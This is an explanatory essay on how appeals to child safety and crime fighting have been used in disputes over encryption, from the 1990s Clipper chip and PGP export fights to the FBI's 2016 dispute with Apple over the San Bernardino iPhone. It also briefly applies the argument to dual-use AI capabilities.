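# Child safety and crime fighting as arguments about encryption, surveillance and dangerous AI capabilities

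## How does an appeal to child safety or crime fighting work as an argument?

People have appealed to child safety and crime fighting in disputes over communications technology since the early 1990s. Police forces, ministers and child-protection groups that want to limit a technology point to abused children, terrorists and drug dealers, while engineers, civil-liberties groups and companies that want it left alone point to dissidents, abuse survivors and ordinary victims of crime. The early disputes concerned encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Later ones concerned software that searches phones and message services for images of abuse. In 2025 and 2026, the same appeals appeared in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) models that can find software flaws, help with biology or generate abuse imagery. Both sides argue for or against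 a general rule by presenting sympathetic cases, meaning specific victims or worthy users.

Here are two invented cases of a familiar kind. A man posing as a teenager persuades a twelve-year-old girl to send him sexual pictures, then blackmails her for more. They use a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read the messages. Nobody at the company can see what is happening, and the abuse goes on for a year until the girl tells a teacher. In the same town, a woman is planning to leave a violent husband who has a friend at the phone company. She arranges a place in a refuge through the same app, and her husband never finds out where she has gone. The girl's case is a reason to weaken the app's encryption and the woman's is a reason to keep it, and neither cancels the other.

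Real exchanges of this sort go back at least to 1994, when Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired* magazine, published a book that quoted the engineer Timothy C. May. May was a leading voice among the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers and privacy advocates who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. Kelly remarked that anonymity seemed perfect for ransom notes, blackmail, insider trading and terrorism. According to Elon University's record of predictions about the internet, May replied by listing other users: whistleblowers, people making confessions or placing dating advertisements, and sellers of advice on do-it-yourself abortion. He added that in the long run the technology "nukes tax collection", so helping these people was evidently not its only appeal. The attorney Jonathan Wallace, in *Nameless in Cyberspace*, defended anonymous speech online by citing Thomas Paine, who first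 published *Common Sense* as the work of "An Englishman", and human rights workers in China.

### The four steps

Written out in full, the case for restricting a technology has four steps:

1. The harm is real and grave.
2. The technology contributes to it.
3. The proposed measure would reduce it.
4. The cost to others is worth paying.

An appeal to child safety or crime fighting justifies a measure only if the harm is real, the technology contributes to it, the measure would reduce it, and the measure's drawbacks are acceptable. A moving case is good evidence of the harm, but campaigners often stop there and don't argue for the other three claims.

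Encryption hid the girl's messages from the company, but that does not show whether it made the abuse possible or made it last longer. The man might have used a service without such encryption that never checks messages, and encryption did not stop the girl from showing an adult her phone. Policy should be based on marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

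Only some measures could have helped her. Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data, for example through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key. If the police may use it only against people they already suspect, it would not have helped, because nobody suspected this man. Client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it, might have found him, depending on what the software looks for. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is "known" if it is already in a database of confirmed images and "new" if it is not. The girl's pictures were new, so a program that only compares files with the database would have missed them all. Only a program that judges unfamiliar pictures by their content had a chance of catching them.

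Suppose, for illustration, that 100 offenders who use encrypted apps escape detection in a given year. If 60 of them would have escaped anyway, because they had other tools or because nobody would have reported them, the other 40 escaped because of encryption. If the proposed measure covers one popular app and 25 of those 40 switch to another, the measure stops 15. Its drawbacks for everyone else then have to be weighed against stopping 15 offenders rather than 100. A campaign can bring a victim of any of the 100 offenders before a parliament, and her story need not reveal whether her abuser was among the 15. The number stopped could also be high, because an app that encrypts every message by default may shelter offenders who would never have looked for a special tool.

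The harms fall mostly on people outside the story. Detectors produce false positives, flagging innocent items, requests or people as harmful. A way in for the police may also let in a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Another risk is scope creep, the extension of a measure beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. For example, software that searches phones for abuse images can search for political leaflets once somebody changes the list of things to look for. Scope creep is a prediction, though, so critics who rely on it need evidence for it, just as supporters need evidence that the measure would work.

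The woman's case needs the same scrutiny. Her husband may have been able to pick up her phone and read everything, in which case encryption did not protect her. A system that opened messages only on a judge's order might never have exposed her, unless her husband was a police officer or somebody stole the key. Defenders of encryption have to show that the danger to her is real, that the technology protects her, that the proposed measure would remove that protection, and that losing it would do more harm than the crimes the measure would prevent. Testimony from a refugee or dissident at a conference shows that the danger is real but often does little to establish the other three points.

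AI models raise the same questions under somewhat different conditions. A dual-use capability is one that serves both protective and harmful ends. The standard example is finding software flaws, which defenders want to repair and intruders want to exploit. How well a rule can control such a capability depends a good deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can filter requests, log them or cut a user off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's control. An order to refuse certain requests can take effect on a hosted model the same day, but it does very little about copies of an open-weight model already on private machines, however terrible the crime that prompted the order. Marginal risk also matters, because a criminal who could get the same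 help from a textbook or an older model gains little from the new one.

### The Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse

Critics of these appeals have a stock phrase for them, the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", a pun on the biblical riders of the Apocalypse. May is usually credited with coining it in 1988, but *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which May later dated to mid-1988, contains the idea and not the phrase. In it, May predicted that the state would try to slow the spread of encryption and anonymous networks by citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders.

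The phrase appears in May's *The Cyphernomicon* (1994), a long set of questions and answers for the mailing list. A subscriber asked in October 1995 what it meant, and aba (1995), in *The Four Horsemen*, replied by copying out two of May's entries. In one, May expected opponents to attack anonymity as a tool for "drug-dealers, money-launderers, terrorists, and pedophiles"; in the other, May noted that newspapers were already complaining about the same four. Then aba gave a recipe for getting what you want "in 4 easy stages". The stages are to choose a thing you want to stop but have no good reason to stop, pick a fear that produces a gut reaction, tell the media loudly that the people everyone fears are using the thing, and announce that the only remedy is to close it, regulate it to death or make everybody's private messages open to tapping.

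The joke contains some real criticism. In describing the media campaign, aba remarked in passing that criminals might use the new thing no more than they use payphones, paper mail or private hotel rooms, which is the point about marginal risk. The claim that there is only one remedy ignores whether that remedy works and whether a less burdensome one would do. But the recipe is wrong to start by assuming bad faith. A detective who has spent years on abuse cases has a moral reason for wanting access to messages, though the detective may still be mistaken about the measure.

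Some of the mockery was tactical. R. A. Hettinga (2004), in *A Proposed Nomenclature for the Four Horseman of The Infocalypse*, gave the riders joke names in the style of the ghosts in the video game *Pac-Man*, because "Humor is good leverage". Some of it slid into denying the harm. *Will "Hate Speech" Become the Fifth Horseman of the Apocalypse?*, an essay in Wallace's web magazine The Ethical Spectacle, joked that worried parents had found no advertisements for "Jack's House'O'Crack" and no site offering bargain assault rifles. That is poor evidence against the harm, because dealers and abusers have good reason to stay off public web pages, and the dispute over encryption was about private messages.

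The crimes are real, so giving the appeal a nickname does not refute it. May had conceded this before the nickname existed. "Many of these concerns will be valid," May wrote in the manifesto, which foresees a trade in stolen material and even markets for assassination and extortion. May accepted that cryptography would contribute to such crimes, but argued in the *Cyphernomicon* that governments could not stop most uses of it short of establishing a police state, and that privacy was worth having "even if means some criminals cannot be caught". Many people will think May was willing to tolerate far too much crime for the sake of privacy, but this is at least a position that a police chief could answer with evidence.

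### Why a single case persuades

The "identifiable victim effect" is the finding that people give more to help one particular person than to help a larger number whom they know only as a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports some of the most widely cited experiments on it. In one, an experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a student centre at a Pennsylvania university and paid each of them five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey. They also received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained figures on hunger in Africa, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Half the participants had first read a brief lesson explaining that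 people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Those who had not read it gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures. Among those who had, the average fell to $1.36 for Rokia and barely changed for the figures, at $1.26.

A further experiment, with 159 people, bears more closely on political argument. The average donation was $2.38 when the letter gave only Rokia's story, $1.14 when it gave only the figures, and $1.43 when it gave both. Adding the figures to her story therefore lowered the average donation by about 95 cents. Small and colleagues explained this as a quick emotional response dampened by slower deliberation, which creates no sympathy for the larger number of people. If they were right, campaigners on either side would do best to show the victim and leave out the numbers, even though people need numbers to judge a technology's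 contribution to the problem or a measure's effect and drawbacks.

Later work has cast doubt on the result. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that the two letters differed in much more than the number of victims. Rokia's had a photograph, a story and an account of what the money would do for her, while the other had bullet points, no picture and populations that included adults. They therefore showed 924 Americans an appeal about one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions. In a second experiment, with 1,085 people, they varied the text and the pictures separately. Neither experiment produced a significant difference between one victim and many. These were not exact replications, because participants promised part of a possible $50 prize instead of giving cash, but the samples were several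 times as large.

FORRT's register of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and marks it as failed. Maier and colleagues estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. Identifying a victim may still affect people's feelings. In the experiments of *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child raised the emotion that people reported but did not make them more willing to donate.

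Supporting a law is different from making a gift, and older research on policy support pointed the other way. Hart and colleagues cite experiments by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare policies more when poverty was presented as a national problem than when it was presented through one poor person. They also cite a study by Hart in which a story about many endangered polar bears won more support for climate policy than a story about one. One suggested reason is that audiences blame the individual, for example by holding a poor person responsible for being poor. Few people would blame an abused child, so the pattern may not carry over to CSAM. It is easier to imagine people blaming a drug buyer, or a suspect who wants to keep a phone locked.

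## How were criminals, children and dissidents used in the encryption fight of the 1990s?

The American government first argued against strong encryption in telephone calls, citing mainly drug dealers and terrorists. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that fitted between the base and handset of a telephone and scrambled calls to anyone with a similar box. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government worried that criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs ciphers for the government, hurriedly designed a system that the police could tap. AT&T agreed to use it, and in return the government promised to buy many of the boxes. The Clinton administration announced the new system, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993.

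### How the Clipper chip worked

Clipper was a form of key escrow. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed and kept secret. For each call, the two devices agreed on a session key, a string of 80 ones and zeros that both used to scramble and unscramble the conversation. There are 2⁸⁰ possible keys, about a trillion trillion, so an eavesdropper could not realistically guess the right one.

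Each chip also held its own permanent secret number, the unit key. The manufacturer split a copy of this key into two parts, K₁ and K₂, and gave one to each of two government agencies, the escrow agents. The full key was K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ compares the two parts digit by digit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. An agent could learn nothing about the key from one part alone, because every possible unit key was still consistent with it.

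At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-digit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contained the chip's serial number (32 digits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 digits) and a checksum (16 digits), a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips. Police with a wiretap order would work backwards:

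1. They recorded the call and its LEAF.
2. They decrypted the LEAF with the family key, which gave them the serial number and the still-encrypted session key.
3. They showed their authorisation to the two escrow agents, who each handed over their part of that chip's unit key.
4. They combined the parts, decrypted the session key with the result, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

Once they had the unit key, the police could read every later call from that device without going back to the agents.

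All this depended on users sending a genuine LEAF, so a receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid one. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this safeguard on a card supplied by the NSA. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key inside the LEAF. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random string passes about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. A cheat could therefore feed random strings to a chip until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real LEAF. Skipjack would still encrypt the call at full strength, but police who tried to decrypt it would get only nonsense.

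*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the attack, and a leaked draft had already reached the front page of the *Times*. The New York Times (1994) explained that the flaw let two people hold a conversation that the police could not unscramble, but did not let outsiders listen in. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for the standard, replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective (NIST, 1994). That was fair for ordinary users, and a criminal prepared to go to this trouble could have used some other cipher anyway. But the flaw broke a promise made by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the best-known academic supporter of Clipper. In *Encryption and Law Enforcement*, Denning (1994) had assured readers that criminals would be unable to use the strong cipher against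 the police.

### The criminals and children in the government's case

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) warned that "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals" could use encryption, and it used a drug-smuggling ring as an example to explain how a wiretap would work. When the administration adopted Clipper as policy in February 1994, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) repeated the same list, which did not mention children.

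At first, the FBI's stories about children did not concern encryption. A month before the Clipper announcement, Denning (1993) defended an FBI proposal to make digital telephone networks easier to tap. Denning cited, among other successes, a case in which intercepted calls, faxes and bulletin-board messages stopped two men from kidnapping and murdering a child for a film. The case was evidence that wiretaps could save a child, but not that encryption had ever hindered an investigation.

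In July 1993, James Kallstrom of the FBI told a government advisory board that encrypted files had slowed the investigation of an international child pornography ring on the West Coast, which might also have been smuggling children. As Denning reported in 1994, Kallstrom also acknowledged that there were no "dead bodies" yet and that telephone conversations were 99 per cent of the issue. The proposed measure was a chip for telephones, although the child pornography case concerned computer files.

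In a 1994 *Wired* article (excerpted in Elon University's archive), Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, described a "high-tech pedophile" in Santa Clara, California, who had encrypted his files with PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free encryption program. The police suspected that the files included a diary of his contacts with boys, and a detective feared that there were children in need of help whom the police would never reach. The detective's fear was reasonable, but a Clipper telephone would not have given the police access to files on a computer disk. A sister chip, Capstone, was designed for data sent between computers, but both chips were voluntary, and a man who already had PGP for free had no reason to buy either.

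Supporters of Clipper had a better argument than Baker's example. They expected most criminals to use whatever was in the shops. Denning reasoned that manufacturers would not bother to make other devices without a large legal market, and that criminals have to telephone people outside their own circle, who would have the standard equipment. *Phone-Scrambling Chip Stirs a Debate on Privacy* (Rozansky, 1994) reports that defenders of the chip also saw criminals as often careless, and recalled that the World Trade Center bombers had tried to get back the deposit on their rented truck. Clipper might well have caught criminals that careless if it had become the default.

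FBI director Louis Freeh took some time to bring children into the argument. In the testimony from March to May 1995 collected in *Efforts to Ban Encryption*, he spoke of drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers. The collection is by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a leading opponent of the FBI's plans. In July 1996, in *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, Freeh (1996) told senators about a suspect who had encrypted child pornography before sending it over the internet, alongside the spy Aldrich Ames, a drug trafficker and anti-government militias. A year later, the Associated Press account of a similar hearing, *FBI Wants Computer Decoding Ability* (Burrell 1997), put children first, listing "child molestation, child pornography and drug trafficking" as the crimes for which Freeh said offenders were turning to computers.

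The change probably had more to do with the internet than with a new public-relations plan. As people moved online, investigators found more abuse images there. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace*, a survey of criminal uses of encryption, reports that suspects in the FBI's national child pornography investigation often used PGP. By 1997 the FBI also wanted access to e-mail and stored files, so its proposal did apply to the child pornography cases it described.

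Freeh's evidence that encryption was defeating the police was thinner. In *Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Freeh (1997) reported that encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved interceptions in 1996, up from 5 in 1995. Over three years, computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 per cent of the total. Freeh did not say how many of those 140 investigations failed. The cases he named also showed little obstruction. Ames's handlers had told him to encrypt files, but he had pleaded guilty in 1994. The police had already seized the laptop of a man who plotted to blow up 11 airliners, and a New York jury had convicted the plotters in 1996. Only the drug trafficker, who used a telephone scrambler, had clearly frustrated a wiretap. Freeh also described two men who intended to kidnap, molest and kill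 a boy, but the surveillance had worked in that case.

Critics found the choice of examples misleading. In Rozansky's article, Dave Banisar of EPIC complained of "a couple of horror stories about child molesters or whatever" when about 70 per cent of wiretap cases concerned drugs. Denning put the share at almost two-thirds. Banisar also pointed out that in one of the FBI's favourite cases, a Chicago gang's plot to shoot down an airliner, the gang had bought its stolen rocket in an FBI sting.

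The public does not seem to have been persuaded. Denning told Rozansky that people cared far more about crime than about privacy. But Time (1994) had reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds said protecting the privacy of calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed Clipper after hearing what it was.

### Dissidents, witnesses and companies

Opponents also had sympathetic cases, many involving PGP. Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer, released the program in 1991. It uses public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it, so strangers can correspond safely without first meeting to exchange a code.

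PGP soon spread abroad, and American law treated encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation. In October 1993 Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that Amnesty International was using the program, and read out an e-mail from Latvia predicting that PGP would "help democratic people if necessary" if dictatorship returned to Russia (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993). He conceded that cryptography could help criminals hide, and compared this to the pollution from cars. Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without bringing charges. Zimmermann later wrote that human rights work had been a purpose of the program from the start, but that saying so during the investigation would have helped prosecutors prove intent (*PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, 2021).

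That March a worker for a network of human rights agencies in the Balkans wrote to thank Zimmermann. Security police in Zagreb had seized the group's computers to find out who had complained about the police, and the writer had spent 13 days in prison for refusing to reveal the passphrases. Zimmermann asked for examples to put before Congress. The writer replied that Congress might not like human rights groups evading the police, and so suggested a case about "Good" citizens. Extremists had attacked and raped a young woman from Albania who had converted from Islam to Christianity. The group hid her in Hungary, where two armed men raided its office and copied files they thought were about her. PGP kept them from reading the files, and the Netherlands later granted her asylum. Like the FBI, the writer chose a victim to suit the audience, but was unusually open about doing so.

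Better evidence came from Guatemala. *Letters to Phil from human rights groups* includes a signed account by Ball (1999), a specialist at the American Association for the Advancement of Science who had trained the users in person. All four of the country's large human rights monitoring projects used PGP. One encrypted its database every night because it contained the names of witnesses to atrocities, and a death squad might raid the office. As far as Ball knew, nothing leaked. The work was dangerous. In 1998, days after the Catholic Church's project published its report, the project's director, Bishop Juan José Gerardi, was murdered.

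In a 2000 e-mail from the Kosova Information Office in Stockholm, the writer said that a brother who had fought for the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) believed PGP had saved hundreds of fighters and helped units retreat with some 8,000 civilians. The story is second-hand and comes from an interested party. It also resembles what Baker had mocked in *Wired* as the "far-fetched notion" of guerrillas with bandoleers sending PGP messages to bring down a tyrant. The FBI could have used the story just as well, since the American envoy Robert Gelbard had called the KLA a terrorist group in 1998.

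These cases counted more against some of the government's plans than others. A voluntary telephone chip in America would not have affected a database in Guatemala City. The export rules did some harm, but people got round them by carrying floppy disks from Europe, which also suggests that the rules did little to contain the software. The main threat to such users was key escrow as a worldwide standard, which Freeh wanted. He told the Senate in 1996 that the European Union was moving towards a similar system. Under such a scheme, the police in Zagreb might have needed only a sympathetic judge to get a user's keys.

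Companies had a less moving case but more influence. Rozansky reported that IBM and the International Chamber of Commerce opposed Clipper, and that only two of the 320 people who answered the government's request for comments supported it. An official of the Software Publishers Association counted 340 foreign encryption products in 31 countries, all competing with American firms that could not export their own strong versions. Foreign customers were also unlikely to want a system whose keys Washington held.

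Freeh answered in 1996 that strong foreign products existed but were not yet built into the basic software that people used. That was a reasonable point, but his 1997 testimony raised a bigger problem for the FBI. He said companies would want spare keys for their stored files in case an employee lost one or became dishonest, but only the police needed to decrypt messages in transit. There was therefore no commercial demand for escrow of communications, which the FBI wanted most, so the government would have to bring it about through subsidies, export privileges or compulsion.

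### Export limits, Bernstein and the National Research Council

The government applied pressure mainly through export licences. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but for much of the 1990s companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (40 ones and zeros). There are about 1.1 trillion such keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so the government's older Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used 56-bit keys, had 65,536 times as many.

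Even the 56-bit keys used by DES were not safe for long. Zimmermann's 1993 testimony described a design by the engineer Michael Wiener for a $1 million machine that could try every DES key in seven hours. The same machine could try every 40-bit key in less than half a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a cheaper machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. In late 1996 the government had begun to allow exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to develop "key recovery", which was largely a new name for key escrow. Many companies did not want to maintain a strong version for America and a weak one for everybody else, so the export limits also weakened products sold in America.

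Daniel Bernstein challenged the licences in court. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle with its source code, the text in which a programmer writes a program. The State Department said he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and Zimmermann supported him with evidence in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*. In 1996 the federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and she later ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they required official permission before publication. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that officials had too much discretion to refuse a licence. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more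 of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules first and the rehearing never took place. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding, though another appeals court also held in 2000 that source code is speech.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, weighed the competing interests most thoroughly. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, was requested by Congress and written by a committee of 16 that included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen members had security clearances and received classified briefings, and they concluded that the secret material was not essential to the main policy questions. Their conclusion is important because officials often suggest that critics would change their minds if they could see the secret evidence.

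The committee accepted that encryption would make some investigations harder, but concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, partly because encryption prevents crimes such as the theft of business secrets. It recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any kind of encryption. It also recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them, and making 56-bit DES products easy to export. It advised the government to try escrow in its own communications before promoting it to others, and to help the police develop new technical skills. The committee argued better than either side did by citing victims, because it weighed the crimes encryption would hide against the crimes it would prevent.

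In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. The government had abandoned Clipper years earlier, although NIST did not formally withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until October 2015.

### Which forecasts came true

Critics had predicted that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and they were right about what officials wanted. In 1993 the White House declined to rule out legal restrictions on stronger devices, saying its policy review would consider the question. In July 1996 Freeh told a senator that if the voluntary approach failed, "we would look at mandatory controls". *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow* (McCullagh, 1997) reported that Freeh and other law enforcement officials had asked a Senate panel to require a back door in every encryption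 product sold in the country, "like an airbag in a car". Congress never passed such a law.

The government's forecasts about the market were wrong. Denning thought that Clipper might become the de facto standard for telephone encryption, and Baker expected key escrow to be "around for quite a while", but AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it. Blaze attributes this to the risk of keeping a huge database of keys and to cost, since Clipper needed special hardware when software could do the same job almost for free. Zimmermann's 1993 claim to Congress that nobody could stop the spread of cryptography was closer to what happened, although export limits did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for years.

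The rule that limited exported software to weak keys was meant to help American agencies read foreign traffic, but it still left ordinary people's web connections open to attack fifteen years after the government relaxed it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using "export-grade" keys, which programmers had left in their software since the 1990s.

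Other forecasts cannot be tested. Hardly anyone used Clipper, so nobody can say how many careless criminals it would have caught had it succeeded, or whether the escrow agents would have kept the keys safe. Zimmermann's warning that a government with the wrong technology "could very well be the last government we ever elect" was not tested in the United States either. The detective's fear about children whom the police would never reach is impossible to check, since a child nobody finds is not counted. Nor can anyone check how many lives PGP saved. Ball could show that witnesses were in danger and that their names stayed secret, but not who would have died otherwise. Some critics accepted that there would be losses to safety. "You're giving up some safety in exchange for personal freedom," the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Rozansky.

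Freeh's main prediction was that widespread encryption without key recovery would "devastate" the fight against crime and terrorism. After leaving the FBI, he argued that this had already begun. LinuxSecurity's *Former FBI chief takes on encryption* quotes his testimony that terrorists and drug traffickers had been able to exploit a "huge vulnerability". Some certainly used encryption, but nothing like devastation followed in the first decade after the export rules fell. The American violent crime rate in 2010 was little more than half that of 1991, though mostly for reasons unrelated to cryptography, and Blaze found that encryption had not prevented the police from getting evidence in any wiretap reported for 2010. This was not a full test of Freeh's prediction, because most telephone calls and text messages in 2010 still crossed networks whose operators could hand them to the police. Phone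 makers and messaging services began to turn on encryption by default in the mid-2010s.

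## Did the police cases for access to encrypted phones hold up?

In September 2014 Apple announced that iPhones would encrypt their contents by default, using a key that depended on the user's passcode and that Apple did not hold. Google said Android phones would follow. Until then, police with a warrant could often send a locked iPhone to Apple and get the data back. James Comey, the FBI's director, responded a month later with *Going Dark* (Comey, 2014), a speech at the Brookings Institution.

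Comey distinguished "data in motion", the calls and messages that police intercept with a wiretap, from "data at rest", which is stored on a device they have seized. Apple's change mainly affected data at rest. Comey wanted companies to build in a way to obey court orders, which he called a "front door". Apple had pointed out that police could still get the copies many users keep on its servers, but Comey replied that people with something to hide would be the most likely to avoid making them. He also argued that ordering a suspect to hand over the password would not solve the problem, because a child abuser would rather serve 30 days for contempt of court than risk 30 years for child pornography.

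### Comey's five cases

Comey then described five crimes in which phones had supplied evidence. The Associated Press checked four of them within days (*Not all cases cited by FBI hinge on access to data*, 2014), and The Intercept checked three (*The FBI Director's Evidence Against Encryption Is Pathetic*, 2014).

| Case | What Comey said the phones showed | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana: a sex offender posing as a girl lured a 12-year-old boy into his taxi and murdered him | Messages on both phones showed how he enticed the boy | Police suspected him because of his stranded taxi and his record. He had left keys and footprints. The messages did help to convict him |
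| Los Angeles: parents beat their two-year-old daughter to death | Texts proved that the mother caused the death and the father did not stop it | Prosecutors said the texts drove the parents to seek a plea deal. Officials already had a long record of abuse |
| Kansas City: a heroin ring caused 12 overdoses, five of them fatal | Texts outlined the distribution chain | Investigators relied on months of undercover purchases |
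| Sacramento: a hit-and-run driver killed a man and four dogs | Location data put the driver at the scene and showed that he fled the state | Damage to the car and his own admission identified him. The phone company's records also placed him nearby |
| Kansas: several teenagers faced a false accusation of rape | A deleted video cleared them | Neither outlet examined this case |

The Los Angeles case was the strongest because there were no witnesses and the texts showed what each parent knew and did. The Intercept objected that the county could have prevented the girl's death by acting on its own records. That is a serious criticism, but prosecutors still had to prove who killed her. Some of the texts had gone to relatives, however, so police might have found those on the relatives' phones.

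Comey acknowledged that officers had got the evidence they needed in all five cases, so none of them showed encryption defeating the police. When a reporter asked for a case in which phone data had saved somebody from harm, Comey said he had asked state and local police for examples and had not found one yet. Ronald Hosko, a retired FBI official, had already claimed in the *Washington Post* that the new encryption would have prevented the rescue of a kidnap victim in North Carolina, but the newspaper had to publish a correction.

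Default encryption was only a month old, so Comey could hardly have had a long list of failures. A year later, the Manhattan district attorney's office provided better evidence, reporting that it had been unable to carry out 111 search warrants for iPhones in cases that included homicide and the sexual abuse of a child. In Louisiana, Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, was shot dead at her front door in April 2015. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but a year later the police still could not open the phone. Nobody knows whether the diary would have named the killer.

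### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer had issued to him. It was locked with a numeric passcode, and police feared that ten wrong guesses would erase the data. The phone also imposed increasingly long waits between guesses.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of by hand, and remove the added delays. Apple could do this by writing a special version of its operating system, which it would have to sign cryptographically because an iPhone will not run system software without Apple's signature.

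The FBI would then have tried every passcode in turn. According to Apple's security guide, the phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check each one. Trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. A six-character code mixing digits and lower-case letters has about 2.2 billion possibilities and would take up to five and a half years. Apple's help would therefore have opened phones with short numeric codes but done little against a careful criminal with a longer one.

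Apple refused, saying in *A Message to Our Customers* (Apple, 2016) that it had already handed over the data it held but that this software would be too dangerous to create. It argued that the technique would work on any number of phones once it existed, that criminals would turn to other encryption tools, and that the government should have gone to Congress instead of relying on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law on court orders.

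The first argument was weaker than Apple made it sound. The order let Apple tie the software to this one phone's identifier, and a thief who changed the identifier would have invalidated the signature. The risk came more from repeated orders. If one judge could order this, so could others, and Apple would have needed a standing team to produce such software, giving thieves and foreign governments a target. The government was already pursuing Apple over a phone in a New York drug case, and the Manhattan prosecutors had many more phones waiting.

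No higher court settled the question. On 21 March the government told the court that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone, and a week later it reported success and withdrew. According to The Daily Beast's *How an Australian Hacking Firm Helped the Feds*, the outside party was Azimuth, a hacking firm that received $900,000. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) that the phone contained information only about Farook's work and nothing about the plot. The New York case also ended when investigators got into the phone involved, according to MacRumors' *FBI Director Expects Legal Battle Over Encryption to Continue* (2016).

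Comey had told Congress that the FBI needed Apple's help to open the phone. In *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the Justice Department's inspector general found that this was accurate when Comey said it, because the FBI could not yet open the phone itself. But the FBI had not tried hard to find another way in. Its unit for phones in criminal cases never asked outside vendors for help. The chief of a second unit, which had closer ties to national security work, told the inspector general that nobody had asked for his help until a general appeal at a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He then called a vendor he knew was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution, and the vendor finished it in about a month.

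The chief of the first unit asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" and acknowledged his frustration that the case against Apple could not go forward. Amy Hess, the senior official who had asked for an inquiry, said the phone had been the "poster child" for the FBI's campaign, and she worried that the unit chief had kept quiet about a solution to win a court ruling. The inspector general found no evidence of that. The FBI disputed part of the account, saying the vendor had developed the method without prompting, but the inspector general thought the testimony of several officials suggested otherwise.

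A later attack gave the FBI a better example, because both the contents of the phones and the delay in reaching them mattered. In December 2019 a Saudi air force officer training at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, killed three sailors. Apple again declined to unlock the gunman's two iPhones. The FBI got into them without Apple's help in May 2020 and found that he had been in touch with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen for years. Christopher Wray, by then the FBI's director, said the delay of more than four months had seriously hampered the investigation. Buying a way in also has drawbacks. Few local police forces can pay $900,000 to open a burglary suspect's phone, and such a technique works only while the flaw it depends on remains unfixed in everyone else's phones.

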